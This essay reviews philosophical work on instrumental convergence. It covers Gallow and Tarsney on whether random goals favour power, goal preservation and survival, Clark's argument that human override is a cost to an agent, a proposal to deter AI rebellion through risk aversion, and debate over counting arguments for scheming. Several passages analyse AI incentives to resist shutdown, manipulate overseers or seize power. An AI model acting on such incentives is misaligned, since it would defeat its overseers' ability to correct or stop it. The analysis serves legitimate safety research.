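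In the last row, Sia values a result at a × (change in temperature) + b × (change in brightness), where a and b are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0. Whichever direction Sia likes best, it would rather go 10 units that way than 1, so it always uses the strong tool. This is partly because the values of large changes are ten times as spread out as those of small ones. In the other three rows, the values of all results are equally spread out, so the differences come entirely from which results resemble each other.

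In all four rows, each act still has an even chance of beating any other. Proposition 3 can therefore be true even when every agent in a population chooses the more powerful tool. Gallow's conditions do not lead to that outcome here, but this is because of the independence condition, not because of anything about rational choice.

Tarsney also drops independence, arguing that ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't justify it. He calls a utility function randomly generated if its distribution meets three other conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is, no region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the probability that an agent values every outcome equally must be zero. These conditions allow correlated desires, but they don't accommodate the readers' objection. Because of the swapping condition, no two outcomes can tend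 to be closer in value than any other two, so small changes to a room can't tend to be closer in value to each other than large ones are.

Gallow did not answer the readers who objected to independence, but he did reply to someone else who doubted that his models had much to do with reality. He wrote that his account of rationality is standard expected utility theory, so objections should focus on his probability distribution over Sia's desires. He asked anyone who objected to that distribution to say which one he should use instead. He said he had picked the most natural one he could think of and had meant to be charitable to Bostrom, given the orthogonality thesis.

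The challenge is fair to people who claim that most goals favour power. As the table shows, they can get almost any answer by changing which results resemble each other, so they need to defend a particular pattern of resemblance. It is less of an answer to critics who share Gallow's conclusion but reject his argument for it, such as the reader who thought that only the training process could supply a non-arbitrary distribution. Gallow's own choice isn't neutral either. Even if we don't know whether Sia likes warm rooms, we can expect that if it likes a room at 20 degrees, it will like the same room at 21.

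Replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals. They suggest assuming more about the system's surroundings instead, for example, that people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or survival would then be more likely to end in catastrophe.

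Harsh treatment would change which acts are open to Sia and what they lead to. But Proposition 3 covers every one-off decision, so in such a decision Sia's surroundings cannot change how likely it is to prefer one act to another, as long as its desires meet Gallow's conditions. To predict which act an AI system would prefer, Cappelen and colleagues would also need an assumption about what the system wants. Their proposal leaves room for one, because it separately estimates how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

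## Randomly drawn desires over a sequence of decisions

An agent that gathers resources or improves its technology usually benefits only through choices it makes later. Proposition 3 covers only one-off decisions, so it leaves out much of what makes power useful. In the second half of his paper, Gallow keeps his conditions on Sia's random desires but gives Sia a series of decisions. This time he finds some convergence, because Sia tends to keep its present desires and to choose acts that leave it more choices later. He denies that favouring more choices is the same as tending to seek power or to survive, though he accepts that these tendencies may overlap in particular decisions.

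### Two ways to choose in stages

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a sequence of decisions. A resolute chooser starts by comparing contingency plans, which specify what it will do at every choice it might face. It picks the best plan and keeps to it, even if another act later has higher expected utility. A sophisticated chooser doesn't trust its later self to keep to a plan. It works out what it would choose at the last stage, takes that as given when it considers the stage before, and works back to the present in this way.

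Suppose Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and get home safely, but their song will make him want to steer onto the rocks. A resolute Ulysses listens and holds his course because that was the plan. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he would change course, so he blocks his ears or has his crew tie him to the mast. Gallow notes that an agent that can bind its later self this way will behave just like a resolute chooser.

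A resolute Sia treats a series of decisions as a single choice among plans, so the earlier propositions apply to plans. Given any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, and if its desires are all drawn from the same bell curve, it is more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. A sophisticated Sia decides separately at each stage. The two normally act the same way if Sia's desires stay the same and it updates its probabilities in the standard way.

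### Take or Wait

Gallow's main example is a game with a different prize each day. Sia can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. There are n prizes, and Sia has to take the last one if it has passed up all the others. Gallow stipulates that worlds differ only in Sia's choices and the prize Sia receives, so no plan leaves more to chance than another.

If the values of the n prizes are independent draws from the same bell curve, each prize is equally likely to be the best, so taking the first is best only one time in n. Sia therefore waits on the first day with a probability of 75 per cent if there are four prizes and 99 per cent if there are 100.

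A resolute Sia usually waits because all but one of the plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia usually waits because it compares the first prize with the best of the others. The first prize has an even chance of beating any given one of the others, but it rarely beats them all. Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open rely on a similar comparison.

The tendency to wait weakens as fewer prizes remain. With four prizes, a Sia that has declined every earlier prize takes the second with a probability of one third and the third with a probability of one half. The later prizes are no better on average than the first, so Sia tends to wait only because waiting keeps several of them available.

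### Keeping present desires

Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia must either keep or change its desires, and will then choose between a and b. The new desires would make it choose a. If Sia cares only about whether it gets a or b, it never has a reason to change. If it already prefers a, it gets a either way, and if it prefers b, it gets b only by keeping its desires.

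Sia might also care whether its desires change, so Gallow describes the decision with four worlds:

- Sia keeps its desires and gets a.
- Sia keeps its desires and gets b.
- Sia changes its desires and gets a.
- Sia changes its desires and gets b.

The last world won't come about, because a changed Sia would choose option a. So Sia compares one world in which it changes with the better of two in which it doesn't. Gallow concludes that it will keep its desires more than half the time. If the values of the worlds are independent draws from the same bell curve, it will keep them exactly two thirds of the time, because each of the three attainable worlds is equally likely to be the best.

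Whether Sia can predict its new desires makes little difference. If they were equally likely to make it choose a or b, changing would be worth the average of two worlds, and Sia would keep its desires about 70 per cent of the time. The number of later options matters more. If there are nine instead of two, and Sia knows which one its new desires would make it choose, it keeps its present desires 90 per cent of the time. As in Take or Wait, it usually prefers to make its later choice by its present standards.

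The tendency has exceptions. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. Sia should still press the left button, because if it refused in order to protect its desires, it would never press the button it cares about.

Wanting to keep a goal is also different from wanting to survive. Evan R. Murphy, a commenter on the draft, suggested that the first implies the second, because a dead agent no longer has its goal. Gallow replied that a dead agent hasn't kept its desires but hasn't changed them either, and his result is only about changes in desires.

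Even so, Gallow accepts that Sia may resist being shut down if people want to shut it down to change its desires. Sia could then see people as an ongoing threat. But people might also help Sia get what it wants, depending on what that is, and Gallow doubts that a bias towards keeping its desires would outweigh every other influence on a real decision.

### More choices without more safety

Gallow uses repeated Russian roulette to distinguish having more choices from staying alive. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six. If it survives, it faces the same choice again.

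Suppose there are at most five rounds. Sia then has six plans, one for each number of times it could play from zero to five, and only the plan of never playing begins with the safe option. If a resolute Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, it plays in the first round five times out of six. Averaged over the six plans, its probability of dying is about 33 per cent, although it would be certain to survive if it never played.

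Treating each plan as equally likely to be best is a simplification, because the plans that involve playing leave more to chance. If there are at most two rounds, and the values of all the possible histories are independent draws from the same bell curve, Sia begins by playing about 64 per cent of the time, slightly less than the two thirds that equal chances would give. Most random desires still favour the risk, because only playing can lead to another choice.

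The example shows that the two tendencies are distinct, but its result depends on the unusual assumption that staying safe ends Sia's choices. An agent that stays alive normally has many more to make. If the safe option also led to the next round, playing would offer no extra choices and would risk losing the ones Sia had. So the example doesn't show that a preference for more choices usually makes an agent reckless.

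Someone might still argue that people threaten Sia's existence, so Sia will have more choices if it gets rid of them. Gallow answers that a future without people might contain very few choices, because deliberating agents tend to force decisions on one another. A plan that leads to human extinction could therefore involve fewer choices than one that keeps people around.

This answer treats a choice that others force on Sia as equal to any other. That makes sense under Gallow's conditions, because Sia can have strong and unrelated desires about every detail of history. But an agent that cared only about paperclips would not benefit from having to decide how to answer a neighbour's complaint, and it would lose a great deal if the neighbour destroyed its factory, even if the loss gave it many new decisions to make. The number of choices is a poor measure of such an agent's power, so Gallow's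 answer gives little reassurance about that agent. The same problem affects any attempt to infer a dangerous tendency from the number of choices alone.

### Plans that share a first step

A stronger objection came from Jeremy Gillen, who had proposed the model with a million time steps. In the discussion of the draft, collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gillen argued that Proposition 3 addresses the wrong question once A and B are whole plans. He compared a plan to make a million small changes with a plan to improve technology first and then make 999,999 larger changes. Random desires are equally likely to favour either plan, but nearly all the best plans could still begin with improving technology. He suggested asking whether Sia, with n first acts to choose from, is more than 1/n likely to choose a particular one.

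A small example shows that the two claims are compatible. Suppose Sia can either take a tool and then bring about any one of four outcomes, or leave the tool and choose between two other outcomes. This gives Sia six plans. If their values are independent draws from the same bell curve, any plan has an even chance of beating any other, and each has a one in six chance of being the best. Four of the six plans begin with taking the tool, so taking it has a two in three chance of being the best first step.

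Gallow had already granted part of this in the message Gillen was answering. Gallow wrote that if an early act leads to more choices, more plans will include it, which makes Sia more likely to choose it. But he thought plans for gaining power would also be somewhat less predictable, which makes Sia less likely to choose them. He had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in Gillen's model.

Either effect can be stronger in the example with six plans. Suppose the two plans without the tool have guaranteed results, but each plan with the tool could lead to any of several equally likely worlds that no other plan can bring about.

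| Possible results of each tool plan | Probability that taking the tool is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 48% |

As the number of possible results grows, the probability approaches 25 per cent, because with very many results Sia takes the tool only if both other plans are worse than average.

These figures assume that Sia must choose an outcome before the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose instead that the tool is equally likely to be either of two types, each offering four outcomes of its own, and that Sia learns which type it has before deciding how to use it. Taking the tool is then best about 69 per cent of the time. Gallow's point about unpredictability is therefore weaker when an agent can examine a new technology before deciding how to use it.

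Gillen's model needs a further assumption to produce convergence. He wanted the number of available acts to stay the same after Sia improved its technology, so that neither of Gallow's two effects would apply. The state of his world is a list of 1,000 numbers. Sia can raise or lower any of them by 0.01, or by 0.1 once it has better technology. Its first act is therefore either one of 2,000 small changes or the improvement in technology, and the same number of plans follows each. If every plan leads to a different world and Sia's desires about those worlds are independent, the probability that improving technology is the best first act is 1 in 2,001, which is exactly 1/n, so there is no convergence.

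The improvement becomes attractive if Sia's desires have some structure, for example if it wants some of the numbers to be as high as possible. Gillen acknowledged that his result depended "a little" on the distribution over desires, but in this model it depends almost entirely on that distribution. His general point holds regardless of the distribution, because the example with six plans satisfies all of Gallow's conditions.

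Proposition 3 therefore remains true of complete plans, but it gives no reason to expect Sia not to begin by acquiring power. Gallow can still insist that gaining power need not lead to more plans, and that extra plans may count for less if their results are uncertain. He concludes that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. This conclusion is modest, because Bostrom claimed convergence only for a wide range of situations, which allows for exceptions. Settling the dispute would require establishing how often gaining power opens up more of the results an agent might want, but Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia could face.

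### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Gallow found that random desires often favour keeping one's goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. While the agent still has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to take the means, and once it abandons the goal, it no longer needs them. They conclude that giving up the goal doesn't make the agent irrational at any time.

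A critic tested the argument with the example of Marian, a painter who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose her goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. Suppose she paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, and she leaves it unfinished. Southan and colleagues would say that she was never instrumentally irrational. The critic argued that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it.

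Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that an agent should normally secure the means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself. If Marian gives up the goal, she never fails to achieve a goal she still has. The critic answered that an agent is irrational because it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

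The critic is right on the account of rational choice that Gallow uses. Sia's desires rank complete histories, and Sia applies its present ranking to all of them. If Marian values a history with a blue wall at 1 and any other history at 0, and pressing the button has no downside, then pressing it has the higher expected utility. Her desires tomorrow will affect what she does, but not how she ranks the results today.

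An agent could instead judge each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. It would then have no reason to protect its present goal. A commenter pointed out that such an agent would have a reason to adopt a very easy goal immediately. Southan replied that the argument is only that abandoning a goal leaves no goal unsatisfied, and isn't about what would satisfy an agent most. But this still means disregarding what the agent now wants for the future, and people who predict that machines will protect their goals usually have in mind agents whose present goals concern the future.

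Southan accepts that preserving a goal is usually rational and opposes only the claim that rationality requires it. A machine might also protect its goals for other reasons, such as its training. In Gallow's four-world example, Sia decides by its present desires, so the timing problem doesn't undermine his finding that Sia is more likely than not to keep them.

### Human override as a cost

A different response to Gallow avoids random desires altogether. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that people's power to stop or redirect an agent is a cost to it under almost any goal that takes time to achieve. Let X* be how much of its goal the agent can expect to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that someone does, and L the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect to achieve

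X* − vL

Suppose X* is 100, L is 60 and v is 10 per cent. The agent can expect to achieve 94, or 97 if it could halve the probability of intervention. Since v lowers the expected achievement whenever L is positive, Clark doesn't need to specify which goals are likely, and so avoids Gallow's challenge to name a better distribution over desires.

Clark's argument still depends on assumptions about the goal. It applies only if the agent has to keep operating with the same objective until it succeeds, which excludes an agent that wants to be destroyed now and one that can hand its task to someone else. Clark also excludes goals that can't be achieved without human welfare, and compares only cases in which people provide the agent with the same resources. He grants that Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation. In Clark's argument, the reason to survive comes from the goal itself,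 because an agent that needs a year to finish its work can't finish if someone switches it off today.

Clark concedes that knowing the direction of the effect without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction". In the example, the agent gains 3 units if the probability of intervention is halved. If it would lose 5 units by persuading or evading its overseers, it does better to accept the risk. Clark's formula supports a version of the usefulness claim, since the agent would benefit if people were less likely to intervene. The pursuit claim also requires comparing the possible ways of making intervention less likely, including what the agent would lose by each.

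Clark separately considers goals that do require human welfare. An agent with such a goal can't achieve it by getting rid of humanity, but it might still gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to a handful of overseers barely changes the total. Clark says manipulation would no longer help the agent if its goal made the overseers' autonomy a strict constraint, or counted everyone's loss when the people in charge can no longer be held to account.

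All this assumes that the agent expects no benefit from being corrected. Suppose half of all interventions reduce what it achieves by 60 units and the other half prevent mistakes that would have lost it 80. An intervention then gains the agent 10 units on average, so L is −10. With the same 10 per cent probability of intervention, the agent can expect to achieve 101 units instead of 100, and making people less likely to intervene would leave it worse off by its own standards. This can be true even if the agent is certain of its goal, as long as it expects people to catch errors in how it pursues that goal.

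## Protection or promotion: different goals want different kinds of power

Tarsney compares an agent's possible positions by what it could bring about from each one, rather than by how many choices each one offers. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and he tries to state that truth precisely and work out how much we can predict from it.

### What an agent could bring about

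Tarsney's agent follows a path through a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and the list of these probabilities is called a "lottery". An agent's power at a given point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it could obtain from there.

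Suppose a town will build a park, a library or a school. An agent with no influence faces a single lottery, say a probability of 1/3 for each building. Another agent can lobby for any one of the three, which raises that building's probability to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/4. It can choose any of these three lotteries, or any mixture of them by choosing at random what to lobby for. If it picks each building with equal probability, each building's chance of being built is 1/3 again.

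The agent in Tarsney's model maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities won't change. It can assign any utilities to the final outcomes, whereas the agents in Turner and colleagues' model add up discounted rewards for the states they pass through. Tarsney draws the utility function at random under three conditions that express ignorance of the agent's goals: all outcomes are interchangeable, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability (he calls this regularity), and complete indifference has probability zero.

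When this random agent chooses between two positions, a way of ranking them is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it. The ranking is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1. Here "always" means under every distribution that meets the three conditions, so a single exception refutes a claim of convergence.

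### Four definitions of more power

Tarsney considers four definitions, each of which makes precise the idea that a more powerful agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
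| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and at least one more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

Inclusion has a forerunner in economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later pick one from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility finds a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and Kreps showed that such a person can be understood as unsure of their own future tastes. In Tarsney's version, the observer is unsure of the agent's tastes, though the agent knows them.

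Suppose the agent can lobby for the park but not for the other buildings. This is more power than having no influence, because the agent could still decline to lobby. The agent benefits only if it values the park above the average of the other two. If the utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution, half of all agents benefit. The other half are indifferent and choose at random, so 75 per cent choose to have the influence. The general proof has the same structure. Adding a new lottery never hurts, and any lottery outside the smaller set is better than everything inside it for some utility function and for all those close to it. Regularity gives those functions a positive probability.

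An agent that can lobby for any of the three buildings can shift their probabilities away from 1/3 each in whichever direction it likes. Lobbying for its favourite raises its expected utility by a quarter of the difference between the favourite's utility and the average of all three. That gain is positive unless the agent is indifferent among the buildings, so every agent with a preference has reason to want this power.

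The permuted definitions are based on the idea that power shouldn't depend on which outcomes an agent can influence. Being able to lobby only for the library is as much power as being able to lobby only for the park. But if we can swap outcomes when comparing options, the option with more lotteries may not attract any more agents. In an example of Tarsney's, adapted to the town, one option gives the park, library and school probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the park and the library turns the first option into one of the two lotteries in the second, so the second confers more power. Yet agents that prefer the park to the library take the first option and agents that prefer the library take the second, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery appeals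 only to agents that would have taken the second option anyway.

This changes if an option lets the agent adjust the outcome in every direction, because agents that would otherwise slightly prefer the alternative can then choose it. Suppose the first option gives the park 50 per cent and the two other buildings 25 per cent each. The second gives the library 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, but lets the agent move five percentage points from any building to any other. An agent that prefers the library to the park takes the second option. So does an agent that prefers the park, if the difference in utility between the park and the library is less than a fifth of the difference between its favourite and least favourite buildings. With independent uniform utilities, about 57 per cent of agents take the second option.

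Both permuted results need a restriction that Tarsney doesn't state. They hold if relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, as Turner and colleagues require in their theorems, but they can fail if it moves three outcomes round in a circle. Suppose one lottery gives the park, library and school probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Each is a relabelled copy of the other, so according to the results a random agent should be equally likely to choose either. But if nearly every agent wants just one building, and is equally likely to want any of the three, agents that want the park choose the first lottery and those that want the library or the school choose the second, so about two thirds of agents choose the second.

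### Paying for power

Gallow warned that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney quotes the warning and accepts that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary. But he points out that they have consequences for what an agent would risk.

Suppose an agent without influence can try to gain the ability to lobby for any building, and if it fails, the town builds whatever the agent likes least. An agent that values the park at 1 and the others at 0 expects a value of 1/3 without influence and 1/2 with it, so it will try if the probability of failure is below 1/3. An agent that values both the park and the library at 1 expects 2/3 without influence and 3/4 with it, so it will try only if the probability of failure is below 1/9. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the buildings would accept some risk of failure, but how much depends on its goal.

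Tarsney also thinks that the definitions cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has no more choices and faces a single lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as destruction, and usually more. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, because the agent can ignore what it learns. To include money and energy, Tarsney has to assume that they would help with any end. The argument about survival works only if outcomes leave out the agent's own fate, because an agent that wants to be destroyed today can't get what it wants by staying alive and doing nothing.

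The larger limitation is that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank an agent's real options, because most acts close off something that others leave open. If Sia repairs the bicycle, it can make later trips faster but can no longer deliver today's milk within 12 minutes, so neither course offers everything the other does. Tarsney compares his results to theorems about free information and infinitely repeated games, which are informative even though real information is not free and real games end. That defence is reasonable when the lost possibilities are minor, but by repairing the bicycle Sia would lose the chance to do the only thing it wants.

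### Ruling out the worst or favouring the best

Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no ranking covering every pair of positions is even weakly convergent. Such a ranking would have let us predict much more.

Suppose the town adds a swimming pool to its list, and the agent can have one of three kinds of influence. A veto rules out one building and leaves the other three equally likely. A promotion raises one building's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. With a shortlist, the agent names two buildings and the town tosses a coin between them. Tarsney's proof uses the first two. The table gives the expected utility of each kind of influence for agents that value the buildings they like at 1 and the rest at 0.

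| Number of buildings the agent likes | Veto | Promotion | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Two | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one building prefers the veto to the promotion, because the veto lets it rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that likes only one building prefers the promotion. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly every agent is of the first kind and another in which nearly every agent is of the second, so a random agent almost certainly chooses the veto under the first distribution and the promotion under the second. Any complete ranking must place one of these two options at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong under one of the distributions.

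For agents with more finely graded preferences, the veto is better when the average of the two middle utilities is higher than the average of the highest and the lowest. With utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, for example, the veto gives an expected utility of 0.83 and the promotion gives 0.75. If the four utilities are independent draws from the same bell curve, as Gallow often assumes, each is better half the time.

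Power can still be compared in some cases, as with the shortlist. An agent with a shortlist can reproduce the veto by naming two of the three acceptable buildings at random, and the promotion by naming its favourite and a random second building. So the shortlist confers more power than either by the inclusion definition, and an agent does no worse with it, whatever its goal.

Tarsney considers whether a numerical measure could fill the gaps. One candidate is the average, over every set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give to that set. By this measure the veto and the promotion are exactly equal, at about 0.65. The veto is better for getting one of any three given buildings (1 against 5/6), the promotion is better for getting one particular building (1/2 against 1/3), and the two differences cancel. Yet if nearly every agent liked only one building, nearly every agent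 would choose the promotion.

Turner and colleagues had already found that their measure of power could mispredict choices. In the environment where the more powerful action was optimal only a third of the time, that action led to a power of 3/4 and the alternative led to 2/3. Proposition 5 is more general, because it rules out any complete measure that doesn't use information about the agents' goals.

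Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it finds most outcomes nearly perfect, and hard to please if it finds most of them nearly worthless. The first wants protection from the few bad outcomes, while the second wants to make the few good ones more likely. Other agents fall in between. One that sorts outcomes into a good half and a bad half mainly wants to be sure of something in the good half, which is why the agent that likes two buildings gains so much from a shortlist. To predict which kind of power an agent would choose, we need to know something about how it got its goals. An assistant unsure which of these goals its principals had would have reason to ask before choosing between the veto and the promotion.

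### Near-absolute power

If an agent was able to get any building it wanted with certainty, its utility would be 1 in every row of the table. Tarsney calls this ability absolute power. No position offers any agent a higher expected utility, so the differences between protection and promotion no longer matter for an agent with absolute power.

Absolute power is an idealisation and may be impossible, but an agent's expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries on offer, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any one building a probability of 0.97, leaving the other three at 0.01 each. If it likes only one building, this power is worth 0.97 to it, against 0.5 for the promotion. If it dislikes only one, the power is worth 0.99, slightly less than the veto it might already have. Tarsney's claim allows for such cases, since he thinks near-absolute power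 would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would have serious downsides for them.

The chance of success also matters. Suppose an agent with no influence has an equal chance of getting each of the four buildings. It could try for absolute power, but if it fails, it will get a building it dislikes. An agent that likes only one building will try if its chance of success is above 25 per cent. The thresholds for agents that like two or three buildings are 50 and 75 per cent, so all three kinds of agent will try when success is nearly certain.

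*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, which would make them easier to satisfy. In its main example, the AI's utility for w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 still makes cooperation the better choice. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely.

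As Tarsney's argument would lead us to expect, the proposal doesn't deter an AI that is confident enough of winning. Utility in the example can never exceed 1, so a 51 per cent chance of payment can't be worth more than 0.51, however large the payment. An AI that was 99 per cent sure of winning would therefore rebel. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this and recommends making deals with less powerful systems before any system becomes that confident. It also warns against making an AI too easy to satisfy. Such an AI might prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394, so it would avoid a gamble for great power but still take a little power when it could do so safely.

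Tarsney contrasts an agent close to absolute power with one that lives among many others, as people do now. In the second case, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power. Pursuing power is usually risky, and it rules out some attractive things, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do. How useful it is depends on whether one agent could get far ahead of everyone else, and we can't work that out from the theory of rational choice.

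### What this leaves of the objections

The argument so far assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. Tarsney concedes that no kind of power would be absolutely convergent if agents could also be strongly averse to seeking it. Weaker kinds of convergence could still hold if agents were just as likely to be attracted to power, but we can assume that balance only while we don't know the agent's goals. If a developer succeeds in training a system to avoid power, the system is more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

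Gallow's grand world decisions, in which no outcome can follow from two different acts, are a bigger problem for the four definitions. If an agent must either seize power or leave it alone, neither act's lotteries can include the other's. Nor can either set have room to spare in every direction, because each act rules out some outcomes. Only permuted inclusion can still apply, and it guarantees no more than even odds. Tarsney's stronger results therefore concern agents that care about what happens and hardly at all about how it comes about. A paperclip maximiser is such an agent, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, a highly intelligent agent need not be.

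Tarsney has a better answer to Thorstad, who objected that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. Inclusion and interiority involve no rearrangement. If one position offers every outcome another does, with room to spare in every direction, an agent with any preferences will want it more by its own utility function. Real cases are hard to find, though. In Thorstad's example, robbing a bank would give him more money but also make him a robber. He couldn't then choose an outcome in which he hadn't robbed it, so inclusion doesn't rank robbing above staying honest.

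Thorstad concludes that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without substantial assumptions about the agents and how they learn. Proposition 5 supports him for most ordinary choices, where agents with different goals want different kinds of power. Near-absolute power is the exception, because it would benefit an agent with almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted to help people would be tempted by it, so the temptation alone doesn't show what an agent would do with the power. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves.

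He says that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He is right that critics can't reassure anyone merely by showing that the odds are no higher than even, but Gallow's even odds apply only to a comparison between two acts.

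## The goals that training gives language models

Gallow and Tarsney both reason about agents whose goals are drawn at random, but whatever goals an AI system has come from training, in which developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour suits them. A reader who commented on *Instrumental Convergence?* thought this was the decisive objection. The reader argued that phrases such as "most goals" are arbitrary at best and perhaps incoherent. On this view, the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that real training procedures produce, and it is "far from obvious" that this one is dangerous.

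If the reader is right, Gallow's even odds are as uninformative about a trained system as Turner's majorities. Gallow might not object, since his draft ends by calling for empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have.

### Counting goals and counting networks

Belrose and Pope (2024) make the objection more general in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticise an argument from the researcher Joe Carlsmith about "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to escape and gain power. In this argument, a system that behaves well because it means well needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and other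 things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply with the example that Turner later borrowed, in which networks learned to add from only 992 problems out of 100 million. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can also represent many functions that fit the sample but fail elsewhere. The experimenters deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. Many of these networks were close neighbours of the one that ordinary training finds. The ordinary network classified 98.5 per cent of unseen examples correctly, while these neighbours scored below 53 per cent on a task where guessing scores 50.

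Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but if we treated all its orientations as equally likely, we would expect it to come to rest tilted on an edge or a corner. One could try to save the principle by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in the system, such as a goal stored in its own compartment that directs everything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will have such a compartment. They think that to talk of an AI system's goal is only to summarise patterns in its behaviour, so a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously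 at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Several commenters on the essay agreed that counting all functions equally is wrong, but thought that a better count was available. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network than complicated ones. Weighting functions accordingly correctly predicts that networks learn to add, but still leaves many simple goals as alternatives to the one developers intend. One commenter added that good performance in training can't distinguish between the possible goals of a system clever enough to scheme, since giving the right answers would serve all of them. Another replied that once the goals have weights, counting them adds nothing to the argument. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

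Belrose and Pope are right that the number of bad goals proves little by itself. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes this limit in the definition, saying that the larger group is the better bet only if there is no strong reason to expect the smaller one. But an estimate as low as 0.1 per cent needs such a reason. The addition example is weak support for it because researchers tested those networks on more problems of the same kind, while the worry about power concerns situations that may be quite unlike the training.

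### Understanding what people mean

Thorstad looks at two ways training could go wrong. Developers might reward the wrong thing, or a system might learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. He illustrates the first with an example from Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so it can run more trials.

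Thorstad answers that this would be a danger if people had to write the goal into the machine as a bare formula, but that language models understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

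His example of the second problem is an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. When keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and milder as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also points out that no known case is nearly as severe as the catastrophic pursuit claim requires.

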